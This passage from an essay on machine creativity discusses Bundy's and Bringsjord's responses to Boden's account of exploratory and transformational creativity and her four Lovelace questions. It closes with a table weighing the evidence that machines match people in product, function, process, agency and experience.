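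Bundy (1994), in *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?*, doubts that transformation is a special kind of process, because a program that has rules for changing its rules is just exploring a larger space when it applies them. In a comment on Boden's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Bundy compares this to rugby. Players explore what the rules allow, while the sport's governing body explores possible rules, guided by aims such as safety and excitement. Bundy thinks that when a computer transforms a style, a programmer has usually done the hard part by setting up the larger space.

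This doesn't separate machines from people completely, because people also get many of their aims from others. Schoenberg didn't invent the wish to write expressive music, but he decided for himself that the rule about home keys was in the way of that. Sims's program had no such reason for any of its changes.

Mathematics is a harder case. Bundy discusses a program that proved open conjectures by brute force, sometimes generating millions of formulas before it found a proof. Under Boden's scheme, the program was only searching an existing space, yet we would usually call a person creative for proving the same conjectures. Bundy adds that mathematicians often value a new method of proof more than the proof itself.

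The proofs of 2026 followed the ordinary rules of logic, so at that level they were exploratory, like nearly all human proofs. They could still be transformational in their methods, if those include some that mathematicians had not considered and go on to use. It is too early to tell, partly because nobody can yet read the Riemann proof in full.

The clearest case would be a machine that dropped a rule because it found the rule to be an obstacle, then did valuable work without it. Machine results that fit this description are hard to find. The evolved radio gained a new ability, but, as Boden notes, only by accident.

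### Boden's Lovelace questions

Boden divides Ada Lovelace's doubt about machines into four questions. Selmer Bringsjord, in a commentary printed alongside Bundy's, sets them out with Boden's answers:

1. Can ideas from computing help us understand how human creativity is possible? Yes.
2. Could a computer ever do things that at least appear to be creative? Yes, with some caution.
3. Could a computer ever appear to recognise creativity? Yes, with some caution.
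4. Could a computer ever really be creative? Probably not.

Bringsjord thinks that the last answer casts doubt on the first. If a computer can't really be creative because it only shuffles symbols without understanding them, its programs are unlikely to reveal how Shakespeare came to write *Hamlet*. But a computer model of a storm can help explain storms without producing any rain. Bringsjord's objection holds only if understanding helps produce creative ideas, because the model would then leave out something that needs explaining.

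*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) takes the fourth question to be whether a product's originality could come from the machine alone. This test is too strict because, as Turing pointed out, people also owe a great deal to their teachers. In *Criss-Crossing Creativity*, Bozenhard gives the example of Picasso, who studied Velázquez and Goya before he changed how people paint.

Boden regards the fourth question as philosophical, not scientific. She thinks the answer depends on what meaning is, whether there can be a science of consciousness, and whether we could ever accept a computer as a member of our moral community. The last of these is partly a matter of decision, because we might know everything about how a machine works and still disagree about whether to respect it as we respect a composer.

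She is right that no experiment can tell us how to use the word "really". But a machine might be creative in the same sense as a person in at least five ways, and evidence bears on most of them:

| What is the same | What would show that a machine has it | How the evidence stands |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Its work is as new and valuable as people's when judges don't know who made it, or when others can check it. | Strong in mathematics. Mixed on creativity tests, where the most creative people outscored the models. |
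| Function | Its parts produce, judge and revise ideas, and changing those parts changes its work as we would expect. | Partial. AlphaGo evaluated moves, and changing a language model's planned rhyme changed the line. Patch mosaics involve no judging. |
| Process | It reaches ideas by the same steps as people, makes similar mistakes, and suffers similar losses when we disrupt corresponding parts. | Weak. There is some resemblance to brain activity, but the designs differ in many ways that Aru describes. |
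| Agency | It chooses problems, changes its goals in the light of what it makes, and has something at stake. | Disputed. Machines pursue goals and correct themselves, but people usually set the task, and there is little sign that machines care about the result. |
| Experience | There is no agreed test, since a zombie composer would behave exactly like a conscious one. | Unknown. Aru reported in 2024 that most researchers on consciousness thought existing AI systems had none. |
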